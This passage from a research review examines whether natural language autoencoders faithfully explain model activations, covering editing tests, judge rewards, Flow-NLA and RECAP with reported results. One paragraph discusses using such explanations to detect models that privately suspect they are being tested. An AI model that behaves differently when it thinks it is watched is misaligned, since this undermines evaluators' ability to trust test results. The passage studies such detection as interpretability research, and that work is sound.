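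The critics are right about the reconstruction score, and the editing experiments don't answer their criticism. The experiments do show that a claim about what a state does can be tested separately, with a test it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes running such tests routinely. An experimenter would edit the part of an explanation that describes the state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim is unverified. If it does, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

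The same problem affects Anthropic's most prominent application, detecting when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that explanations suggested this on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the figure, as we would expect if the model suspected a test. But the explanations might instead reflect a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial". More realistic prompts would weaken that state too, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

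Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing claims about causes. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the explanation alone whether the mark had influenced the model. Scores on this task stopped rising after the first 100 training steps, and none of their improvements to the method helped. They also cite research by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

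### Attempts to make the explanations more reliable

The simplest precaution is to read many explanations and trust only the claims that recur across them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This check works against random inventions, but it wouldn't catch a systematic error, such as the verbaliser writing "the model is softening bad news" whenever it detects an apology, because the same mistake would recur at every token.

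Bazzani and Mossing added a language model as a judge during training, to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Using the judge for only the last 50 training steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is less likely to be false. The judge also can't correct claims about computation, because it can't check them.

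Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward. Suppose an activation is one of four arrows of length 1, pointing right, left, up or down. The explanation "The arrow is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities but earns no reward if the reward is based on squared error. Guessing "right" gives a squared error of 0 if the arrow points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2 with or without the explanation.

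Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and asks it to remove the noise. A noisy version of the right-pointing arrow might point up and to the right. Without the explanation, the reconstructor can't tell whether the original pointed up or right. With it, the answer is clear, so the explanation now earns a reward. Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many levels of noise. The table compares it with ordinary training:

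| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The explanations remained about as useful and became clearer, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the share of bad claims from rising above its level after the warm start, so much of the confabulation existed before the reconstruction reward had any effect. The warm start may teach the verbaliser to confabulate, because it trains the verbaliser to imitate summaries by a model that could read the whole text. The verbaliser receives only a single activation, so it has to guess any detail that the activation doesn't contain.

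Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model instead of its interpreters. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers. Each has to work out a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a certain word appeared in the text. Their error joins the model's usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

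The weight $w$ sets how much the predictors count in training. The model learns to store the chosen facts where simple predictors can recover them. On the invented scenes, new verbalisers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% to 46% of the verbaliser's statements about the chosen words were true, compared with about 6% without RECAP.

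A probe was more reliable than the verbaliser's text. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, a newly trained probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. Dingeto then replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, picking the replacements that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe ranked true claims above these false claims 95% of the time with RECAP but only 51% without it. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

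RECAP helps only with facts that the developer chose in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps if later training omits the predictors. RECAP also guarantees only that the activation contains a fact. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe could therefore confirm that an activation contains the name "Spielberg" even if the name didn't influence the model's verdict.
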